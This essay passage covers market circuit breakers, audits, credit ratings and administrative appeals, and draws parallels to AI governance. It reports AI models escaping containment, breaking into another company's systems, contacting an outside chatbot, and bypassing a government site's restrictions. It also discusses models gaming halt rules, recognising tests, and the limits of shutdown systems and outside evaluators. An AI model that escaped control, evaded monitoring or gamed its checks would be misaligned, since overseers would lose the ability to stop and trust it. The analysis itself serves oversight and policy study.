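The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising, so the pause did not work by removing the seller who had helped start the fall. It gave other people and their programs a moment to place orders, which is how CME Group (2010) explained its role in the recovery. The CME had built the function and had reason to praise it, but the timing of the recovery is hard to explain otherwise.

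Individual shares had no such pause. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier values. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, worth about $40, sold for a cent. Sellers in these trades were matched with token bids that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept them, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades. The paused futures market recovered while trading in some individual shares was still breaking down, though the comparison is imperfect because futures and single shares trade differently.

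In a 2017 study of whether fast traders caused the crash, the economists Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun used records identifying the account behind every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. The most active fast traders did not start the crash and behaved much the same during it as before, but they could not absorb a sale of that size. Their ordinary behaviour had become dangerous in unusual conditions, and testing each trader's software separately would probably not have revealed this danger.

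Within weeks, exchanges began pausing any large company's shares that moved 10 percent in five minutes. Pauses caused a new problem on 24 August 2015, when American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300, mostly on funds that hold baskets of shares. Dealers could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, so they stayed out of the market, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

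### The American rule and its use in March 2020

The market-wide rule has changed several times. Its limits were once set in points, which equalled smaller percentage falls as share prices rose, and on 27 October 1997 they shut the market after a fall of just over 7 percent. The present rule is based on the S&P 500's fall from its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15, but neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the day.

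Traders reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The market never reached 13 percent. In 2021 a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. If the halts were the first good evidence that the rule works, that evidence came 33 years after the 1987 crash. It is modest evidence, because the Federal Reserve was cutting interest rates and buying bonds in the same weeks. Every exchange also stopped together, so, unlike in Mississippi, there was no neighbouring market without a halt for comparison.

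### When a halt speeds up the fall

A seller who expects the market to close has a reason to sell before it does. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, because prices seem drawn to the threshold as they approach it.

Suppose a trader must raise cash today, and a trading halt would make her miss the deadline, which would cost her $3 a share. She can sell now for 50 cents a share less than she hopes to get in an hour. If the chance of a halt is 10 percent, waiting costs her 30 cents a share on average, so she waits. At 20 percent it costs 60 cents, so she sells. Her sale pushes the price closer to the level that triggers a halt, so the next trader faces a higher chance of one.

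*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, models a market with a halt rule. Optimistic investors in the model borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. Nobody can trade during a halt, so the optimists have to sell shares to the pessimists to pay off their loans before it begins. The pessimists' lower valuation then sets the price. Everyone foresees this, so the price drops in advance. The rule makes prices more volatile and a large fall more likely, even though every investor in the model is rational and nobody panics.

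China gave the clearest real example. From 1 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall ended the day. On 4 January the fall reached 7 percent about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January this took about two minutes, and the market closed before ten in the morning. The regulator dropped the rule that evening, saying it had done more harm than good. The CSI 300 went on to lose about a fifth of its value over the month, so the rule did not create the slump, but it probably explains the rush to sell after the two reopenings.

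The Chinese thresholds were only two points apart, and the index had passed both on several days in 2015. The American thresholds are six points apart and start at a level the market rarely reaches, so traders in New York in March 2020 had less reason to rush to sell after trading resumed. The magnet effect is therefore more an argument about where to set the threshold than against having one. Regulators have to guess the right level in advance, and the Chinese regulator chose a poor one.

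### Separating markets and banks

Authorities can divide a system instead of stopping it, so that trouble in one part does not reach the others. Congress did this in 1933 by barring deposit-taking banks from most securities dealing. It repealed the central parts of that law in 1999. Since 2019 the largest British banks have had to keep household deposits in a separate company that has its own capital and cannot do most kinds of trading, an arrangement called ring-fencing.

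Separation wastes resources in ordinary times. If two businesses each need an emergency reserve of £10 million but rarely have emergencies at the same time, they might manage with £12 million if they share it, rather than £20 million. The commission that proposed the British reforms estimated in 2011 that the whole package, which also included larger capital reserves, would cost banks £4–7 billion a year and the economy £1–3 billion. No large British bank has failed since, so the main purpose of ring-fencing has not been tested. When HSBC's ring-fenced bank bought the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank for £1 in March 2023, ministers exempted the purchase from some of the rules.

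Exchanges can separate traders by speed. IEX, an American exchange since 2016, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, enough to stop the fastest firms trading on a price before the exchange has updated it. Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, would go much further. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), which he presented to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August, he proposes one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI.

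This is because he doubts that halts would keep working against capable AI traders. He grants that they have helped to contain flash crashes by letting people work out what is happening and letting slower traders come in as buyers. But he worries about a market in which machines can predict people and people cannot predict the machines. In that market, a halt rule becomes "just another specification to game". An AI trader could push prices towards the threshold when a halt would trap its rivals, or position itself to profit from the auction that reopens trading. It could do this without being malicious, and human traders in 1987 already profited from knowing how portfolio insurance worked.

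Brunnermeier is even more critical of a *kill switch* that would turn AI trading off. Many firms hold one position to offset the risk of another, and an abrupt stop could leave them with only one of the two. Lenders would demand more collateral, and firms would have to sell to raise it. There would be few buyers, because automated dealers now provide most of the buying and selling that everybody else relies on. He argues that once a society depends on AI trading, the switch is an illusion because nobody would dare to use it.

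A separate venue for human traders would make the threat to switch off the fast market believable again. If regulators did so, essential trading could move to the slow market, where people would have stayed practiced at trading without machines. The drawback is that markets would be thinner every day, since buyers in one venue could not easily meet sellers in the other.

The proposal for a separate human market leaves some problems unsettled. A trader there could secretly take advice from an AI system, and the exchange would have trouble detecting it. The two markets would also need some connection, or the same share would have two prices. That connection could spread a crash, as the one between futures and shares did in 2010. Raghuram Rajan argues in *Discussion of Brunnermeier* that people and markets are already complicated, and that it is not obvious AI makes them different in kind. If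 he is right, better-designed halts may be enough, and separation would be an expensive precaution.

### Halting AI systems

AI developers have begun to use halts too. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped part of its training in response and kept its largest planned runs on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was also worried by preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

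On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then halted again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

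OpenAI has since built a central halt system, which it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A halt order stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds. The system acts on the servers that produce the output, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the halt system breaks down, the output of the company's most advanced models stops too, just as a train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure.

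A halt that takes 35 seconds to complete is quick by office standards, but computers can do a lot in that time. The E-mini once fell 12.75 points in half a second. OpenAI has run as many as 10,000 AI agents on one problem, and if each took one action a second, they would take 350,000 actions before the halt was complete. OpenAI says it is trying to shorten the delay.

The company also stops only its own work. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the heads of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A laboratory that pauses alone is in something like Michigan's position in 1933, because its rivals can keep working and may get ahead. Only a government could impose a general pause, and rivals who agreed on one privately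 could face antitrust claims.

Few laws require an AI system to have an off switch. The firmest is in finance. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it by up to sixteen months. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. A state can sometimes force a stop without such a law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost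 three weeks.

### Noticing in time, and living without the system

A halt is useless if nobody notices the harm. Bank runs and crashes are easy to notice, because queues form and prices are public. Faults inside a firm can be harder to see, even when they are expensive. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending out unintended orders. The system had emailed staff 97 times about an error before the market opened, but nobody recognised the emails as warnings. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders and lost more than $460 million. In June 2026 an AI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site, and nobody reported it to the authorities until September. A system that wrongly rejected one loan applicant in fifty might go unnoticed for years, because each applicant would see only her own refusal.

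People must also be able to manage without whatever has stopped. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months at the start of the First World War, and daily life went on. In 1933 Americans managed a week without banks, but they probably could not have managed four months. OpenAI could stop training for eleven days because nobody outside the company was using the unfinished models. Anthropic's customers lost models they were using, but could switch to older or rival ones.

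A hospital or tax office that had dismissed the staff who once did the work could not recover so easily. Brunnermeier compares keeping trained staff to keeping cash in reserve. When card payments failed during the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, people could pay only in cash. Some central banks keep emergency supplies of it for such failures, although most customers prefer to pay electronically. Keeping people trained to do a job that machines do more cheaply would also be an expense, and a firm that paid it alone would have higher costs than its competitors until it needed those people.

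## Published accounts, audits and credit ratings

When Knight Capital's trading software malfunctioned in 2012, the losses showed up within the hour. Most trouble inside a company develops more slowly and is easier to hide. Managers can pay old investors with new investors' money for years, and a shareholder who sees only the dividends cannot tell. Few shareholders could assess the company's finances even with full access to its files, so they rely on outsiders who can.

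### How strangers check a company

Common accounting rules make companies comparable. If every firm has to count a sale when it delivers the goods, rather than when a manager expects an order, an investor can compare a brewery with a railway without knowing how to run either. An auditor from an outside accounting firm tests whether the accounts follow the rules. She checks a sample of invoices, asks the bank to confirm how much cash the company holds, and asks customers by letter what they owe. Then she signs an opinion, which the company publishes with its accounts.

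Many lenders want something shorter than a borrower's published accounts. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. A fund manager who owns 500 bonds can read their grades in minutes.

Investors then need to know only whether the people who did the checking were competent and had reason to be honest. That is easier to judge than whether the company is sound, but investors have often got it wrong. In December 1938 investigators found that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had invented about $19 million of its $87 million of assets. Its auditors had checked the paperwork for drugs supposedly held in Canadian warehouses but had never visited the warehouses, which the profession's rules didn't require. From 1939 American auditors had to watch companies count their inventory.

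### The scandals behind the Securities Acts

In 1868 the directors of the Erie Railway secretly created new shares and sold them to Cornelius Vanderbilt, who was trying to buy control of the company. The newspapers followed the fight for months, but Congress did not require companies to tell investors the truth about themselves until 1933. Kansas passed a law in 1911 requiring an official to approve securities before anyone could sell them there, and nearly every other state followed. Sellers avoided these laws by mailing their offers from another state.

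After the crash of 1929, a Senate committee investigated Wall Street. Its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, showed in February 1933 that National City Bank's securities arm had sold the public $90 million of Peruvian bonds, although the bank's staff had warned that Peru had a bad record of repaying debt. Peru defaulted in 1931. A House committee estimated that half of the $50 billion of securities sold in the decade after the First World War had proved worthless. That figure dates from the bottom of the Depression, so it includes securities of honest businesses that the slump had ruined.

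The Securities Act of 1933 required companies offering securities to the public to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. If the accounts contain a serious falsehood, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the accountant. The accountant avoids liability only by proving that he investigated reasonably. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and required companies listed on an exchange to keep reporting every year. Neither law lets officials forbid a bad investment, so a company may sell shares in a hopeless venture as long as it describes the venture honestly.

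Counting from the Erie affair to the 1934 Act, the delay was 66 years.

### Whether disclosure worked

The economist George Stigler doubted that the Acts had helped anyone. In 1964 he compared new share issues from the 1920s with new issues from around 1950. In both periods, buyers lost about a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues held up somewhat better after that, but he thought the difference too small and uneven to credit to the SEC. The results of new issues also varied much less in the later period. Stigler took this to mean that the SEC had kept risky companies out of the market, though it could equally mean that there were fewer frauds. The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that Stigler's own figures favoured the SEC once he had corrected some errors. The two periods also differed in much more than their securities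 laws, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the Acts.

George Benston made a better comparison in 1973. By 1934, 94 percent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside auditors and about 62 percent published their sales. The new Act forced the rest to publish their sales too. If investors had badly needed the sales figures, the share prices of these companies should have moved differently from the others. Benston found no measurable difference. But his test could detect only the value of the sales figures, because both groups came under the new regulator at the same time and any gain in confidence that raised all listed shares would have cancelled out.

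A 1964 extension of the law allowed a stronger test. The 1934 rules did not cover companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange, until Congress extended them to the larger ones. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared these companies with listed companies of similar size and valuation, for which the rules had not changed. Some over-the-counter companies already published much of what the law now required, so the economists could also check whether the effect was larger for companies that had to publish more new information.

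From the law's proposal until it took effect, shares in the most affected companies gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent more than shares in the comparison companies, depending on the method. They also beat expectations by about 3.5 percent in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply. In a summary of the study, Greenstone and colleagues concluded that the benefits to shareholders substantially outweighed the cost of compliance.

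This is good evidence that investors valued disclosure, but it doesn't show that society gained as much as shareholders did. Part of the gain may have come at the expense of managers who could no longer enrich themselves as freely, and the study could not measure how much. If 1964 is the first version of the rules with convincing evidence behind it, the delay was 96 years rather than 66.

Small companies bore a large share of the burden. In 1999 American regulators began requiring companies quoted on one electronic over-the-counter market to file accounts with the SEC. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz reported in 2005 that about three quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the market rather than comply. Most of their shares moved to a less regulated market, where investors knew even less about them.

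Audits also failed at large companies. Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in December 2001 after years of clean audit opinions. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect auditors.

### Why some markets run on not looking

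Disclosure works better for shares than for short-term debt. Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth 150 or 50, so it should sell for about 100. A buyer who learns the value in advance can avoid paying 100 for a share worth 50, which saves her 25 on average. Almost any fact about the company is therefore useful to investors, and they pay analysts to look for such facts.

Now take a claim that promises 100 and pays 80 if things go badly. If the chance of the bad state is 1 percent, the claim is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 80 = 99.8. A buyer who knew the state in advance would avoid a loss of 19.8 one time in a hundred:

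0.01 × (99.8 − 80) ≈ 0.2

If checking costs 1, nobody checks. Buyer and seller are equally ignorant, and each knows that the other is, so they trade without argument.

Then bad news raises the chance of the bad state to 20 percent. The claim is now worth 96, a drop of less than 4 percent. But the value of knowing is sixteen times what it was:

0.20 × (96 − 80) = 3.2

Checking is now profitable for everybody, because the chance of the bad state has passed about 5 percent. Buyers who have checked will pay 96 only for good claims, so a seller who has not checked sells the good ones and is left with the bad. A buyer who has not checked suspects that the seller has, and offers 80. Nobody will sell a good claim at that price, so trade stops.

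A seller who needs cash urgently can only lower her price until checking is no longer worth the cost. At a price of 85, a buyer has a 20 percent chance of overpaying by 5, so checking saves him 1 on average, which is what it costs. She has to sell something worth 96 on average for 85. The bad news lowered its average value by 3.8 but lowered the price she can get by nearly 15.

*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2020) makes a fuller version of this argument about banks and the markets where they borrow from day to day. Debt suits these markets because its value barely changes unless something goes badly wrong, and the value of debt secured on other debt changes even less. In the paper's model, it would be best if finding out what the debt is really worth were impossibly expensive. Calm before a crisis is therefore weak evidence that the debt is safe, because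 the calm comes from nobody checking.

*Understanding the role of debt in the financial system* (Holmstrom, 2015) compares money markets to a pawn shop. A man who needs money could sell his watch, but he and the buyer would have to agree on its value. If he pawns it, the broker needs to know only that it would sell for more than the loan. Holmstrom calls this state "no questions asked" and thinks it is how money markets look when they work well. He argues that reformers who want them to be as transparent as stock markets misunderstand their purpose.

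Bankers have sometimes hidden information on purpose. During nineteenth-century panics, the New York Clearing House, an association of the city's banks, stopped publishing figures for each bank and published only the total. This kept depositors from singling out the weakest members.

But secrecy is safe only when there is a large enough cushion to absorb losses. If nobody examines the loans, a lender can let their quality slip and still find buyers. Openness has also ended a panic when the state stood ready to cover any shortfall it revealed. In May 2009 American regulators published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury had promised to supply any money they could not raise elsewhere, and confidence improved. Roosevelt had done much the same in 1933, when he vouched for the banks he reopened.

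### Ratings in 2007 and 2008

The mortgage securities of the 2000s traded in a no-questions-asked market of this kind, with credit ratings in place of the pawnbroker's rough valuation. Bankers pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. Losses fell first on holders of the bottom tranche and reached holders of the top tranche only after everyone below them had lost everything.

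This could turn risky loans into a claim that looked safe. For example, a bank could pool two loans of 100, each with a 10 percent chance that the borrower repays nothing, and sell a top claim on the first 100 repaid. The top claim fails only if both borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of that is 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. If both depend on the same thing, such as house prices, the chance can be as high as 10 percent, even though the loans and the contract are the same.

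*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) uses Moody's records to examine how well ratings of pooled securities held up. By December 2008 pooled securities of all kinds made up over $11 trillion of American bond debt, about 35 percent of the total, and more than half of those Moody's rated had its top grade. Bankers typically structured each deal so that 70 to 85 percent of it was rated AAA. In 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, or slices of these deals, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Ratings of ordinary company bonds had no comparable collapse.

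| | Cuts to pooled securities | Average cut (grades) | Cuts to company bonds | Average cut (grades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 986 | 2.5 | 2,107 | 1.3 |
| 2007 | 8,109 | 4.7 | 1,539 | 1.4 |
| 2008, to 22 September | 36,880 | 5.6 | 1,482 | 2.2 |

The table counts every cut, so a tranche that Moody's cut twice appears twice. The worst results came from securities built from other mortgage securities. In a sample of 534 of these, almost nine tenths of the contents depended on American housing, and about three quarters dated from 2005 and 2006. Of 30 such tranches that the bank Merrill Lynch sold with AAA ratings in 2007, agencies cut 27 to "junk", the range for risky borrowers.

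Many of these securities served as collateral for loans that lasted a day or a week. When house prices fell, lenders had reason for the first time to ask what the securities contained. Few could find out quickly, so they demanded more collateral or refused to lend. Governments lost money and workers lost their jobs as a result, and most of those workers had never heard of the securities.

The bank that created a security also paid for its rating, and it could ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the most generous, a practice known as rating shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later, especially when that rating came from S&P, which suggests that shopping occurred. But over 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, so shopping can explain only part of the failure. They put more weight on statistical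 models that underestimated how many borrowers would default together. Thousands of deals had nearly the same structure, so one mistake in the model affected all of them.

Charging issuers for ratings seems to push grades up. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, and the gap closed after it switched.

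Liability might have offset the influence of the issuers who pay for ratings, but agencies had long argued that a rating is only an opinion. In July 2010 Congress made agencies liable for ratings quoted in an offer of securities, as accountants are for the accounts they audit. The agencies immediately refused to let issuers quote their ratings. Existing rules required a rating in offers of some pooled securities, so those sales stopped. Within days the SEC waived the requirement. Issuers still pay for most ratings.

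### AI companies publish their own risk reports

Most customers of AI companies rely on the product without looking inside it, much as lenders do in a calm money market. A pawnbroker can safely lend against a watch without inspecting it closely because the watch is worth more than the loan. A hospital that relies on a model's advice without checking it has no such collateral to cover a mistake.

Some AI companies now publish assessments of how dangerous their models are. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an outside one by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

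Governments have begun to require some disclosure from AI developers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. It bans seriously misleading statements about those risks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. EU rules that began to apply in August 2025 require developers of the most powerful models to assess the models' risks and report serious incidents to officials. Unlike the Securities Act, neither law requires companies to publish an independent auditor's opinion, though the EU's voluntary code asks for outside evaluators in some cases.

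Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an assessment of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that the flaws staff know about would do little harm, and that severe flaws staff don't know about are very unlikely to run through all of a model's behaviour. If such flaws did exist, it argues, safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which would not meet an accountant's standard of independence.

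Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR reviewed this part in October. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

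The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the company's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too reassured, which is a good reason to have outside reviewers.

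Their agreement is also temporary. If a model is safe because it isn't yet capable of great harm, that reassurance will end as models improve. The other claims may be less independent than they look. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, several of the claims could be wrong at once, much as falling house prices caused mortgages that had looked unrelated to default together.

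### What an AI evaluator lacks

A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with existing rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI has no such rules. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that outsiders could check, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on a test for misbehaviour may mean only that training taught the model to pass the test. Cotra thinks people are talking about auditing AI before the science can support it. Accountants faced a milder version of this problem. They had to learn from the McKesson & Robbins case to inspect inventory, but inventory, unlike an AI model, cannot behave differently because an auditor is checking it.

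Outside evaluators' access to AI companies has improved faster than standards have. In early 2026 METR ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

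The first results came three weeks later and dealt with the risks of using AI to speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

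An audit can still be reliable despite this kind of secrecy. Accountants also keep their working papers private, but the American audit board can read those papers and punish careless work. AI evaluators have no such inspector. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR has to trust that Anthropic showed it everything that mattered.

An unfavourable opinion also has different consequences. The SEC will not accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor says they are wrong. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion, but no regulator could reject the report on that ground.

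Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Some METR employees have close friends at AI companies and share an office building with people who work for them. He thinks many would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. The objection about access is hard to answer, because a listed company must have an auditor, while Anthropic can do without METR. The objection about friendship is weaker so far, given how critical METR's reviews have been. METR has also said that it does not charge AI companies for evaluations, so it avoids the pressure that raised S&P's grades. If every large developer has to hire an evaluator, most evaluators will probably need to charge someone.

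Nobody can sue METR for a mistaken review in the way that shareholders can sue an accountant. A shareholder can show what she paid for her shares and what they turned out to be worth, but someone harmed by an AI system may never have read the review or bought anything from the company. An evaluator also could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and if the law made evaluators liable for all of it, many would refuse to sign, as the rating agencies did in 2010. Evaluators could more easily bear liability for careless work, whatever the outcome, but a court could not recognise careless work until evaluators had agreed on what careful work is.

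## Reasons, appeals and ombudsmen in bureaucratic states

Unlike a shareholder, who can sell her shares if she distrusts a company's auditor, someone refused a pension by the state cannot take her claim to another state. The claimant has to get the office to change its decision or reach someone who can overrule it, without knowing how the office works. Over two and a half centuries, governments built procedures that let people do this, which lawyers call administrative law.

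### How an outsider can contest a decision

Suppose a clerk refuses a pension to a widow whose husband died in April. If the law obliges the office to give reasons, its letter might say that she had been married for eleven months when the rule requires a year. She knows nothing about the office, but she can tell that this is wrong because she married in March of the previous year, thirteen months before he died. If she can also see her file, she may find that someone typed "May" instead of "March".

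If the office won't correct the date, she can appeal to a tribunal, a panel outside the office that decides her claim afresh. Australia has had one for many federal decisions since 1976. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) explains that the tribunal takes the place of the official who made the decision and may consider evidence the official never saw. A court usually checks only whether a decision was lawful, and sends it back to the office if it was not. A court can also declare the rule itself unlawful, which helps everyone the office has applied it to. An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints against other officials, free of charge. Most can only recommend a remedy, but many can investigate a whole programme without waiting for a complaint.

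Judges, too, can review an agency's decisions without understanding its work in detail. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) that as government became more technical, American courts largely stopped asking whether an agency's conclusion was right. They asked instead whether the agency had considered the relevant evidence and given adequate reasons, which it could do and still be wrong.

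### Sweden, the United States and Britain

In 1766 the Swedish parliament passed a Freedom of the Press Act that let people read and print most official documents. King Gustav III seized power six years later and soon restricted press freedom. After army officers deposed his son in 1809, a new constitution restored it and created a parliamentary ombudsman, who could prosecute officials and judges for breaking the law. Sweden's delay in adapting is hard to measure because no single harm marks its start, but the ombudsman came 43 years after the right to see official documents. Finland copied the idea in 1919, Denmark in the 1950s and Britain in 1967.

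In 1887 the US Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, a body of experts, to regulate railways. Caputo writes that if the commissioners misjudged a market when they set freight rates, the shippers who lost money had little recourse, because judges could not evaluate the economics and voters could not remove the commissioners. In the 1930s Congress created more than twenty new agencies in two years, and critics began to call them an unaccountable fourth branch of government. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required agencies to announce most new rules in advance and consider comments on them, and it gave people harmed by agency decisions a general right to go to court. It came 59 years after the commission was created and about a decade after the complaints of the 1930s. People gained a right to see agency files in 1966. Welfare recipients waited until 1970 for the Supreme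 Court to rule, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, that officials must offer a hearing before they stop someone's payments.

In Britain the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Hewart, complained in 1929 that ministers and officials were putting their decisions beyond the reach of the courts. Little changed until the Crichel Down affair. The Air Ministry had bought 725 acres of Dorset farmland in 1938 for bombing practice. When the state no longer needed the land, agriculture officials planned to let it to a tenant they had chosen rather than sell any back to a family who had owned a large part of it. An inquiry condemned their conduct in 1954 and the minister resigned. A committee under Sir Oliver Franks reported in 1957 that tribunals should be open, fair and impartial, and an Act of 1958 gave people the right to ask many tribunals and ministers to explain their decisions. The Franks committee could not consider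 decisions like the one at Crichel Down, for which no tribunal or formal inquiry existed. Britain partly filled that gap in 1967, when it appointed its first ombudsman.

These protections take time and money. Caputo gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency's recent revision of the American limit on fine soot in the air. Changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Companies with lawyers can use such procedures to delay rules they dislike, and delaying a soot limit harms the health of the people who breathe the soot. Appeals are also slow. Australia's tribunal took 38 weeks on average to resolve a case in the eleven months to May 2024, and the median migration case took 127 weeks.

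### How many mistakes appeals correct

The effects of these laws are hard to measure because each usually came into force across a whole country at once. One of the few randomised tests of access to information comes from Delhi, where the political scientists Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto followed slum residents who had applied for ration cards. They asked some, chosen at random, to file a request under India's right-to-information law asking what had happened to their application. Others paid a bribe, brought a letter of support from a charity, or waited. According to the study, published in 2010, people who paid a bribe typically got a card in under three months and people who filed a request in about four, while most of the rest were still waiting almost a year later. The study had fewer than a hundred participants, but the difference was large. Applicants did not need to understand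 how the ration office worked to benefit from filing a request, apparently because officials found it easier to process an application than to explain a delay in writing.

People who appeal often win. Claimants have won roughly two thirds of hearings over Britain's main disability benefit. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the American health programme for older people, the health research organisation KFF found that insurers partly or fully reversed about 82 percent of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed in 2023. But patients and doctors appealed fewer than 12 percent of the 3.2 million refusals.

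A high success rate might mean that the appeal works well, that the first decisions are poor, or that only people with strong cases appeal. It is weak evidence of how often people who never appeal were wrongly refused. If 12 of 100 refusals are appealed and about 10 are reversed, and the other 88 were wrong only a quarter as often as the appealed ones, or about 20 percent of the time, there would be about 18 more wrong refusals. For every person the appeal helped, nearly two would have gone without care they were entitled to.

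The Post Office scandal in Britain, in which faulty software made honest branch managers appear to owe money, shows how slowly such people come forward. In 2020 the Post Office opened a scheme to repay people who had covered shortfalls that did not exist. By March 2021 it had 2,417 eligible claims, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 28 November 2025*. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 30 April 2026* (2026) lists 13,982 claims received by April 2026. On those figures, only about one in six people claimed in the scheme's first year, though the true share is probably somewhat higher because the later total includes unchecked claims. Many people also applied after the government began offering a fixed £75,000 in 2024, which spared them from reconstructing their losses from old accounts.

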